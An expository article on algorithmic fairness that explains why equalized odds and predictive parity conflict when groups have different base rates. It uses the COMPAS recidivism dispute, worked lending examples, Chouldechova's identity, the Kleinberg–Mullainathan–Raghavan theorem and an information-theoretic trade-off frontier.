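# Equalized odds and predictive parity when outcomes and groups are correlated

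## Two measures of fairness and the dispute over COMPAS

A classifier is a rule that uses facts about a person to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Lenders, employers, landlords and courts use classifiers in decisions about people, and some of the predictions are wrong. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how these mistakes affect different groups, such as women and men or Black and white people, and have proposed several statistical standards for judging fairness.

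Equalized odds and predictive parity are two of the best-known measures of fairness. A lender meets equalized odds if applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and the same is true of applicants who would default. A lender meets predictive parity if the same share of approved applicants repays in every group. When one group repays more often than another, a lender who cannot predict repayment perfectly generally cannot meet both measures, even though a fair lender would seem to want both.

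This conflict reached the newspapers in 2016 through an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this. Both sides used the same data, and much of their disagreement was about which fractions to compute.

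### Five numbers from one table

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by whether COMPAS had rated them above low risk and whether they had a new arrest within two years.

| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| New arrest | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

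Statisticians call this a confusion table. The outcome that the tool tries to predict is the label, Y, which equals 1 (positive) for a new arrest and 0 (negative) otherwise, so "positive" carries no praise here. Five numbers follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of people whose label is positive: 3,251 of 7,214, or 45%.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier marks positive: 2,035 of 3,251, or 63%.
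- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the classifier marks positive: 1,282 of 3,963, or 32%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people marked positive whose label is positive: 2,035 of 3,317, or 61%.
- The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of people marked negative whose label is positive: 1,216 of 3,897, or 31%.

The denominators of TPR and FPR are row totals, because these rates describe how the tool had rated people with a known outcome. PPV and FOR describe what later happened to people with a given rating, so their denominators are column totals. Some authors report complements instead, such as the false negative rate (1 − TPR) and the negative predictive value (1 − FOR).

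The fairness standards compare these numbers across groups. Here, A is the group and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. Equalized odds requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) to be the same for every group a, both for y = 1 (equal TPR) and for y = 0 (equal FPR). Separation is the general name for this idea, which also applies to scores. Predictive parity requires P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), the PPV, to be the same for every group. Sufficiency is stricter because it requires the chance of a positive label given each prediction to be the same in every group, which for a yes-or-no classifier means equal PPV and equal FOR.

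The term "predictive parity" has no settled meaning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, use it for equal PPV alone. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses it as a synonym for sufficiency, which also requires equal FORs. The narrower meaning is more useful because a classifier can have equal PPVs across groups while its FORs differ widely, and "sufficiency" can then refer to equality of both.

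### Scores, decisions and calibration

Most tools produce a score, ideally an estimate of the probability that the label is positive, and someone then picks a threshold and treats everyone above it as a yes. COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. ProPublica set the threshold between 4 and 5. Setting it between 7 and 8 would have given a different confusion table from the same scores, with different values of TPR, FPR, PPV and FOR.

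The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from signal processing) plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the actual positives but also flags more of the negatives. The area under the curve, or AUC, is a common summary of how well a score ranks people. *Classification*, a chapter in a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

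Calibration within groups is the counterpart, for scores, of an accurate prediction. It means that among the members of any group who receive score s, a share s have a positive label. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the example of a predicted risk of 15%, which must not mean 17% for white defendants and 13% for Black ones. A score can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) explains that sufficiency requires only that the share of positives at each score be the same in both groups, and that calibration is the special case where this share equals the score. A 1-to-10 score like that of COMPAS is not a probability, but replacing each score with the fraction of people at that score who had a positive label turns it into one.

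A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity in the decisions based on it. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. In one group every approved applicant has a score of 90%, and in the other every approved applicant has a score of 60%. If the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, the PPVs are 90% and 60%. The PPV of a calibrated score is the average score of everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how each group's scores are spread out.

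*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual names for the three stages at which someone can change these numbers. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by resampling it. In-processing adds a fairness requirement to the training, alongside accuracy. Post-processing changes the trained model's output but not the model, and a simple example is setting a separate threshold for each group.

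### The link between group and outcome

This would cause little trouble if every group had the same base rate. In the Broward County data, 51% of the 3,696 Black defendants had a new arrest within two years, against 39% of the 2,454 white defendants. A defendant's race therefore gives some information about the label. This statistical link is called the label-group correlation. With two groups and a binary label, it is non-zero exactly when the base rates differ.

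The usual measure of the link, and the one that Roh and colleagues use, is Pearson's correlation coefficient. Code the groups as A = 1 and A = 0. For two binary variables the coefficient is

ρ = [P(Y=1, A=1) · P(Y=0, A=0) − P(Y=1, A=0) · P(Y=0, A=1)] / √[P(Y=1) · P(Y=0) · P(A=1) · P(A=0)].

A few lines of algebra connect this to the base rates. Let q be the share of people in group 1, p₁ and p₀ the base rates of the two groups, and p the base rate of everyone together. Then P(Y=1, A=1) = q·p₁, P(Y=0, A=0) = (1 − q)(1 − p₀), and so on for the other two cells. Put these into the numerator and most of it cancels, leaving q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀). Dividing by the denominator, √[p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)], gives

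ρ = (p₁ − p₀) · √[ q(1 − q) / ( p(1 − p) ) ].

So the coefficient is the base-rate gap multiplied by a factor that depends on the group sizes and the overall rate of the outcome. When both are fixed, ρ is proportional to the gap, as Roh and colleagues state in a lemma, but otherwise the same gap can produce quite different coefficients. For the Black and white defendants in Broward County, the gap is 12 percentage points and ρ is about 0.12. If Black defendants had made up only 5% of the two groups combined, with the same base rates, ρ would have been about 0.05.

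A group's error rates and predictive values involve only its own members, so they do not depend on its share of the population. The base-rate gap therefore bears more directly than ρ on whether two fairness standards can both hold. For a given population, ρ is a convenient summary of that gap.

### What ProPublica measured and what Northpointe answered

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica article that began the dispute in May 2016, reports that the scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. None asked about race, but some asked, for example, whether a parent had ever been in jail and how many of the defendant's friends took drugs. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to leave out items that correlate with race, such as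 poverty and joblessness, without losing accuracy. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Elsewhere, judges saw them at sentencing. One Wisconsin judge looked at a man's scores, rejected a plea deal that included a year in county jail, and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The judge later reduced the sentence to 18 months.

Each defendant received separate scores for the risk of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. Northpointe labeled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", citing a statement in Northpointe's guide for users that both ranges attract more interest from supervision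 agencies. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations, so the measure reflects police actions as well as defendants' behavior.

ProPublica's counts for the general reoffending score give the following rates.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
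| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica focused on error rates. COMPAS had rated 805 (45%) of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest as higher risk, compared with 349 (23%) of the 1,488 such white defendants. It made the opposite error more often for white defendants, rating 48% of those who reoffended as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants who reoffended. The score for violent crime showed a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. That score was a much poorer predictor, since only about one in five of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent offense.

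Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a higher-risk rating meant much the same thing for both groups, as the PPVs of 63% and 59% suggest. It called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also sided with Northpointe and attributed ProPublica's finding to faulty statistics and data analysis.

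Green (2022) explains in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that ProPublica was applying separation and Northpointe was applying sufficiency. Green writes that COMPAS satisfied sufficiency, but in ProPublica's table it did so only roughly, with a PPV 4 points higher and an FOR 6 points higher for Black defendants. Black defendants had new arrests somewhat more often than white defendants with the same rating, so by the standard of sufficiency the tool was, if anything, slightly lenient toward them, though it was considerably harsher on them by the standard of error rates.

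Part of the dispute was about denominators. In *Machine Bias*, the table row "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" gave the percentage of defendants who didn't reoffend but had been rated higher risk, which was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white ones. The row is easy to misread as the share of higher-risk ratings that proved wrong. That share is 1 − PPV, and it was lower for Black defendants (37%) than for white ones (41%). Northpointe accused ProPublica of presenting one kind of error as the other. ProPublica denied this in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, but made that mistake in a companion reply, describing the 45% as the proportion of higher-risk Black defendants whom the tool had misclassified.

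Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as higher risk had inflated the false positives. ProPublica answered that the disparity was starker with only the high scores counted, because the FPRs were then 16% and 5%, a ratio of three to one. The ratio is larger at this threshold, but the difference shrinks from 21 points to 11. The size of a fairness gap therefore depends on the threshold and on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference.

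ProPublica responded to the charge that it had ignored base rates with two further calculations. One was a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. The other was the likelihood ratio, TPR divided by FPR, which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants, but its own table shows that 59% of the white defendants and 63% of the Black defendants in that group reoffended. A likelihood ratio measures how much a rating changes the odds of reoffending, and the two groups had different odds to begin with.

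Northpointe drew ROC curves for the two groups and based its argument on their similarity. ProPublica complained that the company's smoothing of the curves hid real differences. But even identical curves would not have refuted the complaint about error rates, because one threshold can put two groups at different points on the same curve. At ProPublica's threshold, Black defendants had an FPR of 45% and a TPR of 72%, while white defendants had an FPR of 23% and a TPR of 52%.

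ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between COMPAS scores and criminal records and found that nearly 4% were wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year datasets. Given these errors, the figures are safer as a description of the dataset used in the dispute than as estimates of how often people in Broward County reoffend.

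ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that by the end of 2016, four groups of researchers who took up the dispute had independently concluded that when re-arrest rates differ between two races, no formula can be equally predictive for both and equally wrong for both. Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

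### The same argument about tests, fifty years earlier

Test designers had already faced many of these questions. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, and people soon began to suspect that tests for jobs and college places were discriminatory. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the attempts to define a fair test. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, proposed that a test is biased against a group if a single prediction line, fitted to everyone, consistently predicts too high or too low for that group's members. This definition is similar to sufficiency. Using it, she found little evidence of bias in the SAT at three colleges.

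Thorndike objected in 1971 that such a test could still exclude too many members of a lower-scoring group. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe contains much the same comparison. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk, and 51% of all Black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%.

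In the same year Darlington put the competing ideas into one notation. His criteria relate the correlations between group and outcome, test score and outcome, and group and test score. Suppose the group-outcome correlation is 0.2 and the score-outcome correlation is 0.5. Cleary's criterion then requires a group-score correlation of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, Thorndike's requires 0.2, and a third, which corresponds to separation, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The match with today's definitions of sufficiency and separation is exact only when the variables are jointly normal. No test can meet two of these requirements at once, and Darlington proved that the criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. He noted that Thorndike's value lies between the other two, and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody."

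The modern definitions followed within a few years. In 1973 Cole proposed equal TPRs, and Linn described equal PPVs without recommending them. In 1976 Petersen and Novick wrote down both full pairs of conditions, now called equalized odds and sufficiency. The research then largely stopped. Some researchers had come to think that each criterion involved a value judgment they could not settle with statistics, and in 2001 Cole wrote that about thirty years of work had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

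## Why equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict

Darlington's proof was about correlations between scores, groups and outcomes. For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict can be shown by counting cases. After the COMPAS dispute, Chouldechova (2017) expressed it in one equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, Blue and Green. Five hundred Blue applicants and 300 Green applicants would repay a loan, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. The lender cannot tell exactly who will repay, but it meets equalized odds because in both groups it approves 70% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

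| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would default | 500 | 700 |
| Approved, and would repay (TPR 70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Approved, but would default (FPR 20%) | 100 | 140 |
| PPV | 350 / 450 = 78% | 210 / 350 = 60% |
| FOR | 150 / 550 = 27% | 90 / 650 = 14% |

The lender errs at the same rates in both groups, yet 78% of approved Blue applicants repay and only 60% of approved Green ones do. This is because more Green applicants would default and fewer would repay. At the same FPR and TPR, the lender therefore approves 140 bad loans and 210 good ones in the Green group, compared with 100 bad and 350 good in the Blue group. Similarly, when a medical test has the same error rates everywhere, a larger share of its positive results are false where the disease is rarer.

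### Chouldechova's identity

Bayes' rule turns this into a formula. In a group with base rate p, a share p·TPR of all applicants get a loan and repay it, and a share (1 − p)·FPR get a loan and default. The PPV is the share of good loans among all loans:

PPV = p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR].

The share of bad loans, 1 − PPV, has the same denominator. Dividing PPV by 1 − PPV therefore removes it:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR].

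Before the lender decides, the odds that an applicant repays are 1 to 1 for Blue applicants and 3 to 7, or 0.43, for Green applicants. Approval multiplies these odds by TPR / FPR, which is 3.5 in both groups. The odds become 3.5 for Blue applicants and 1.5 for Green applicants, which correspond to PPVs of 78% and 60%. Because the groups start from different odds, multiplying by the same ratio cannot give them equal PPVs.

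Solving for the FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

The equation linking the base rate, positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate holds for any classifier, whether it is a neural network, a loan officer or a coin toss. The designer of a classifier can influence the last three quantities, but the base rate is, in Chouldechova's words, a constraint "that we have no direct control over".

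Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, solve the same equation for the base rate:

p = PPV·FPR / [PPV·FPR + (1 − PPV)·TPR].

A group with a TPR of 70%, an FPR of 20% and a PPV of 78% must have a base rate of 50%. The Green group's base rate is 30%, so no lender can produce those three numbers for it. If two groups have the same TPR, FPR and PPV, the formula gives the same base rate for both. Groups with different base rates must therefore differ on at least one of the three, unless the formula divides zero by zero. This also applied to COMPAS, whose error rates had to differ between groups at any threshold where its PPVs were equal.

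### What the lender can match

Once the base rate is known, any two of TPR, FPR, PPV and FOR generally determine the other two. The lender can try to match the Green group to the Blue group on any two of these, but it generally can't then choose the other two.

| Green matches Blue on | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR (equalized odds) | 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| TPR and PPV | 70% | 8.6% | 78% | 12% |
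| TPR and FOR | 70% | 66% | 31% | 27% |
| FPR and PPV | impossible | | | |
| FPR and FOR | 30% | 20% | 39% | 27% |
| PPV and FOR (sufficiency) | 14% | 1.7% | 78% | 27% |
| *Blue, for comparison* | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

Garg and colleagues point out that groups can have equal TPRs and equal PPVs if their FPRs differ. If the lender still approves 210 of the 300 Green applicants who would repay, a PPV of 78% allows only 60 bad loans, so the Green FPR has to fall from 20% to 60 / 700, or 8.6%. A Green applicant who would default is then less than half as likely to get a loan as a Blue applicant who would default. Garg and colleagues note that equal TPRs are also compatible with equal negative predictive values, and hence with equal FORs, if the FPRs differ. In this example, matching the FOR would raise the Green FPR to 66%, whereas matching the PPV lowers it.

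Equal FPR and equal PPV are impossible together at these rates. An FPR of 20% produces 140 bad Green loans, and a PPV of 78% would then require 490 good ones, but only 300 Green applicants would repay.

For the Green group, sufficiency has a strange result. A group's base rate is a weighted average of its PPV and its FOR, where the weights are the shares of applicants approved and refused. If s is the share approved,

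30% = s × 77.8% + (1 − s) × 27.3%,

which gives s = 5.4%. The lender may approve only 54 Green applicants, of whom 42 repay. Its TPR falls to 42 / 300, or 14%, so a Green applicant who would repay has a 14% chance of a loan and a Blue one has a 70% chance. A lender that had already matched TPR and PPV could get there by cancelling four out of five Green approvals at random. The PPV would stay the same, and the refused applicants would now include enough good borrowers to bring the FOR up to 27%.

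Whether the lender can reach these points depends on how well it can predict repayment in the Green group, which the group's ROC curve describes. To match TPR and PPV, it must screen out 80 of the 140 bad loans without losing any good ones. This is impossible if its original rule was already the best available at a TPR of 70%. Even the undemanding last row of the table requires the lender to find 54 Green applicants of whom at least 78% would repay. If the Green base rate were 25%, the lender could not reach that row with any ROC curve, because no average of 78% and 27% can equal 25%.

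The lender could also leave the groups unmatched, give everyone a calibrated score and apply one threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with the same base rates, 50% and 30%, and a threshold of 50%. The PPVs are fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the TPRs 71.8% and 47.4%. High scores are less common in the group with the lower base rate, among people with positive labels and among those with negative ones, so its TPR and FPR are both lower.

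In every version, the difference in base rates makes some other measure differ between the groups. The Blue group's odds of repaying are 7/3 times the Green group's. If error rates are equal, the odds of repayment among approved applicants differ by this factor (3.5 for Blue and 1.5 for Green). If TPR and PPV are equal, the FPRs differ by it instead (20% for Blue and 8.6% for Green).

### The exceptions

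Some classifiers do escape the conflict. Smola and Smola find all of them by writing the identity without fractions that can have a zero denominator:

[p / (1 − p)] × TPR × (1 − PPV) = FPR × PPV.

Suppose two groups have the same TPR, FPR and PPV, and the classifier labels at least one person in each group positive. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, and only the base-rate odds can differ on the left. If they do, the other factor on the left, TPR × (1 − PPV), must be zero. Either the TPR is zero and every positive prediction is wrong, or the PPV is 100%, which means every positive prediction is right and the FPR is zero.

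Only a zero FPR is of practical interest. If the lender approved 70% of the good borrowers in each group and no bad ones, it would meet equalized odds and have a PPV of 100% in both groups. Its FORs would still differ, because 150 of the 650 refused Blue applicants (23%) would have repaid, compared with 90 of the 790 refused Green applicants (11%). A zero FPR therefore makes equalized odds compatible with predictive parity in the narrow sense, but not with sufficiency.

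A perfect classifier meets both equalized odds and sufficiency, because in every group its TPR and PPV are 100% and its FPR and FOR are zero. When base rates differ, the only other yes-or-no classifier that meets both is one that is always wrong, and reversing its answers makes it perfect. A lender that ignores the evidence, by approving everyone or tossing a coin for each applicant, has equal error rates across groups, but its PPVs equal the base rates, 50% and 30%, so it violates predictive parity.

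Equal base rates remove the conflict for every classifier. Equal TPRs and FPRs then imply equal PPVs and FORs, and the reverse also holds as long as the predictions carry some information. A lender may still fail to meet either standard. If it has better records on Blue applicants, it may predict their behavior more accurately, and both its error rates and its predictive values may differ between groups.

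### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a counterpart of Chouldechova's result for scores. They combined calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.

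The balance conditions correspond to equal error rates. If good borrowers in the Green group have lower average scores than good borrowers in the Blue group, the score underestimates good Green borrowers more. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs two equations, and the lender's figures are enough to show it. Let x be the average score of applicants who would default and y the average score of those who would repay. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration fixes the total of all the scores in a group. Among people with score s a share s repays, so the scores in the group add up to the number of people who repay. This gives

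Blue: 500x + 500y = 500

Green: 700x + 300y = 300.

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 400x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Since no score can be below 0 or above 1, everyone who would default must have a score of 0 and everyone who would repay must have a score of 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many values of x and y would satisfy both. One solution is to give every applicant the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but is of no use to a lender.

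Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds even when the designer knows the true chance of a positive label for every combination of facts about a person, so more data of the same kind would not remove the conflict. New facts would remove it completely only if they made every outcome certain. The theorem also covers scores that use group membership or involve chance, and it applies equally to a human judge's estimates.

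Smola and Smola show that even weaker assumptions lead to the same conclusion. The proof uses calibration only to fix each group's average score at its base rate. It still works if the averages differ from the base rates, provided they differ by the same amount in both groups. A related theorem in their paper covers scores that are not probabilities, such as the 1-to-10 ratings of COMPAS. If base rates differ and such a score meets both separation and sufficiency, either everyone or no one at each rating has a positive label.

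The results for scores and for decisions overlap but differ. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a yes-or-no classifier as a score with two values, where each value is the share of positives among the people who received that answer. Calibration within groups then amounts to sufficiency, and equal error rates imply the two balance conditions, so their theorem rules out having both equalized odds and sufficiency. Chouldechova requires only equal PPV, not equal FOR, so a classifier with an FPR of zero can be an exception to her result but not to theirs.

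The theorem for scores also doesn't cover decisions made from those scores. A lender whose calibrated scores violate the balance conditions can still choose a different threshold for each group, randomizing some decisions if necessary, so that its approvals have equal TPRs and FPRs. Chouldechova's identity then implies that the PPVs of those approvals will differ between the groups.

### More than two outcomes or groups

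Another argument for the conflict also applies to labels with many values. Under equalized odds, the lender's 560 good loans have the same mix of groups as all 800 people who would repay, of whom 62.5% are Blue. Its 240 bad loans have the same mix as all 1,200 people who would default, of whom 41.7% are Blue. Sufficiency requires these two percentages to be equal, because outcome must be independent of group among approved applicants. The lender could satisfy both criteria only if neither its approvals nor its denials included both people who would repay and people who would default, which would require perfect prediction.

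Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extended the result to any number of outcomes and groups. An example of such a label is a hospital's sorting of patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases. Take a group whose mix of outcomes differs from that of the whole population. Suppose that some prediction sometimes goes to members of this group, and sometimes to people with every possible outcome. Separation and sufficiency then cannot both hold. By Bayes' rule, the two criteria together would require the ratio

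P(Y = k | A = a) / P(Y = k)

to be the same for every outcome k. Since the probabilities in the numerator add up to 1 over all outcomes, and so do those in the denominator, the ratio has to be 1. The group would then have the same mix of outcomes as everyone else, contrary to the assumption. With several groups, one that departs from the overall mix is enough.

Splitting such a label into yes-or-no questions would not prove the same thing. A hospital might satisfy equalized odds across all three categories but not for "emergency" against "everything else", because "everything else" may contain more urgent cases in one group than in another. The split can also change the measured gap. Grazioso and colleagues trained a model to sort people in census data into three classes of income and education. The largest equalized-odds gap between men and women was 33 percentage points. When they compared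 each class with the other two combined, the same predictions gave gaps of 9, 33 and 18 points, so an auditor who tested only one class could have missed most of the difference.

Both criteria can hold when no single prediction goes to people with every outcome. Benger and Ligett (2025) give an example in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. One can picture it as three pass-or-fail tests. Members of the first group pass each test with probability 1/2, and members of the second with probability 1/4. The label records which tests a person passed, so it has eight possible values. It is correlated with group, because 1 in 8 people in the first group pass all three tests, compared with 1 in 64 in the second. The predictor reports only the number of tests passed.

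Separation holds because the record determines the number of tests passed, so people with the same record get the same prediction in either group. Sufficiency also holds. A person who passed exactly two tests has one of three records, and each has probability 1/3 in both groups. The prediction is still far from perfect, because it does not determine which two tests the person passed.

Benger and Ligett explain that in any such case the prediction and the label must carry the same information about the group. Here the number of passes reveals as much about group membership as the full record does, and the remaining detail is equally random in both groups. A predictor can therefore be imprecise about details unrelated to the group, but it must make no mistakes about the part of the label on which the groups differ. When the label has only two values and the base rates are unequal, that part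 is the whole label, so the predictor must make no mistakes at all.

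## How small the two gaps can be made together

A lender that cannot give both groups equal error rates and equal predictive values may still be able to keep the differences small. Suppose the lender ranks Blue and Green applicants equally well, and the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of the same width. Approving 70% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones is one point on a ROC curve. With a slightly stricter threshold for Green applicants, the lender moves to another point, approving 176 of the 300 good Green borrowers and 88 of the 700 bad ones.

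| | Blue | Green, equalized odds | Green, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 70% | 70% | 59% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| PPV | 78% | 60% | 67% |
| FOR | 27% | 14% | 17% |

Under equalized odds, the largest gap is 18 percentage points, in the PPV. With the stricter threshold, no gap is larger than about 11 points. How much further such a compromise can reduce the largest gap depends on the difference in base rates and on how well the lender can predict.

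### Measuring both gaps in bits

Error rates and predictive values have different denominators, so it helps to have one scale for both gaps. Mutual information provides one. It measures how much learning one fact reduces the uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An event with probability p has an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

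A randomly chosen applicant from the lender's 2,000 has a 40% chance of repaying, so the uncertainty about repayment is 0.971 bits. Once the applicant's group is known, the uncertainty is 1 bit for a Blue applicant and 0.881 bits for a Green one, or 0.941 bits on average. Knowing the group therefore reduces the uncertainty by an average of 0.030 bits. This reduction is I(A;Y), the mutual information between group and label. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so it is another measure of the label-group correlation.

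Let R be the prediction, which may be binary or a score. The conditional mutual information I(A;Y | R) is the average amount of information that group A gives about label Y among people with the same prediction. It is zero exactly when sufficiency holds. I(A;R | Y) is the average amount of information that group gives about the prediction among people with the same label, and it is zero exactly when separation holds. Benger and Ligett call these quantities the deviation from sufficiency and the deviation from separation.

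A standard rule of information theory, the chain rule, connects them. What two facts together reveal about a third equals what one of them reveals plus what the other then adds. Applying this to what the prediction and the label together reveal about the group, in both orders, gives

I(A; R,Y) = I(A;R) + I(A;Y | R)

I(A; R,Y) = I(A;Y) + I(A;R | Y).

The left-hand sides are the same, so

deviation from sufficiency = deviation from separation + I(A;Y) − I(A;R).

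Benger and Ligett derive this identity in a proof, but the identity is older. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) states it for data from different environments instead of different groups. It also follows from the formulas for the two deviations in Hertweck and Räz's *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021).

The lender cannot change I(A;Y), which depends only on the applicants, but its rule affects the other three terms. Under equalized odds it approves 45% of Blue applicants and 35% of Green ones, so its decisions carry 0.0075 bits of information about group membership. The deviation from separation is zero, and the deviation from sufficiency is 0.0303 − 0.0075 = 0.0228 bits. The table compares this rule with others for the same applicants, in rounded figures.

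| Rule | Deviation from separation | Deviation from sufficiency | I(A;R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0.0303 | 0 |
| Equalized odds | 0 | 0.0228 | 0.0075 |
| Stricter threshold for Green | 0.0082 | 0.0110 | 0.0274 |
| Sufficiency, with 54 Green approvals | 0.1362 | 0 | 0.1665 |

The stricter threshold halves the deviation from sufficiency and modestly increases the deviation from separation. Approving only 54 Green applicants would remove the remaining deviation from sufficiency but increase the deviation from separation far more.

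The identity implies that, among rules with the same deviation from separation, those whose predictions reveal more about the group come closer to sufficiency. Sufficiency requires the prediction to contain everything that group membership reveals about repayment. A lender who approves everyone reveals nothing about the group, so the deviation from sufficiency is the full 0.030 bits. A perfect predictor reveals exactly as much about the group as the label does, and both deviations are zero.

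Benger and Ligett acknowledge a drawback of measuring fairness in bits. The deviations are averages over everyone, so small groups have little effect on them. If only 5% of the applicants were Green, the deviation from sufficiency under equalized odds would be 0.004 bits instead of 0.023, although the PPVs would still be 78% and 60%. Using the largest gap instead of the average would avoid this, but would give a lot of weight to rare cases, which are hard to estimate.

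### The frontier between separation and sufficiency

Each possible predictor's deviations from separation and sufficiency can be plotted as a point on a graph. Benger and Ligett prove that the set of all these points is convex, so any point on a straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. This is because two predictors can be combined by tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between them and attaching the result of the toss to the prediction. The toss is independent of group and label, so each deviation of the combined predictor is the average of the two original ones.

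The lower edge of the set is the smallest deviation from sufficiency available at each deviation from separation. It is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, if the predictor's features carry all the information that group gives about the label, as they do when group is one of the features. Separation holds exactly at one end of the curve. Giving everyone the same prediction achieves this with a deviation from sufficiency of I(A;Y), but a smaller deviation may be possible. For the lender, I(A;Y) is 0.0303 bits, and equalized odds leaves a deviation of only 0.0228 bits. The curve never rises from there to the other end, where sufficiency holds exactly. Reporting all of a person's features as the "prediction" can achieve sufficiency, since group then adds no information about the label.

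Because the curve is convex, it is steepest near perfect separation and flattest near perfect sufficiency. A designer who starts from a score that is calibrated within groups may therefore move much closer to separation by accepting a small calibration error. Convexity does not guarantee this, because the curve could be nearly straight.

The frontier covers predictors with any number of possible outputs. Choosing between two yes-or-no rules by coin toss gives four outputs, because the prediction has to include the result of the toss. A lender who then reduces these to "approve" and "refuse" may lose some sufficiency, but won't lose any separation. Benger and Ligett prove that processing a prediction further, without new information about the person, can never increase its deviation from separation. So if an early stage of a system enforces full separation, every later stage that relies only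 on its output will satisfy separation too, and can't give up any of it to gain sufficiency.

Accuracy is a third quantity in this trade-off, because predictors at the same point on the frontier can differ in how much information they carry about the label. Benger and Ligett show that permitting a larger deviation from separation never lowers, and may raise, the maximum information a predictor can carry about the label. An early stage that enforces separation may therefore discard information about the label that later stages cannot recover.

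The frontier describes what is possible for someone who knows exactly how features, group and label are related. Benger and Ligett give no algorithm for finding the predictors on it, and leave an efficient one as an open problem. They illustrate the frontier by drawing 10,000 random predictors for an invented population whose features have only four possible values.

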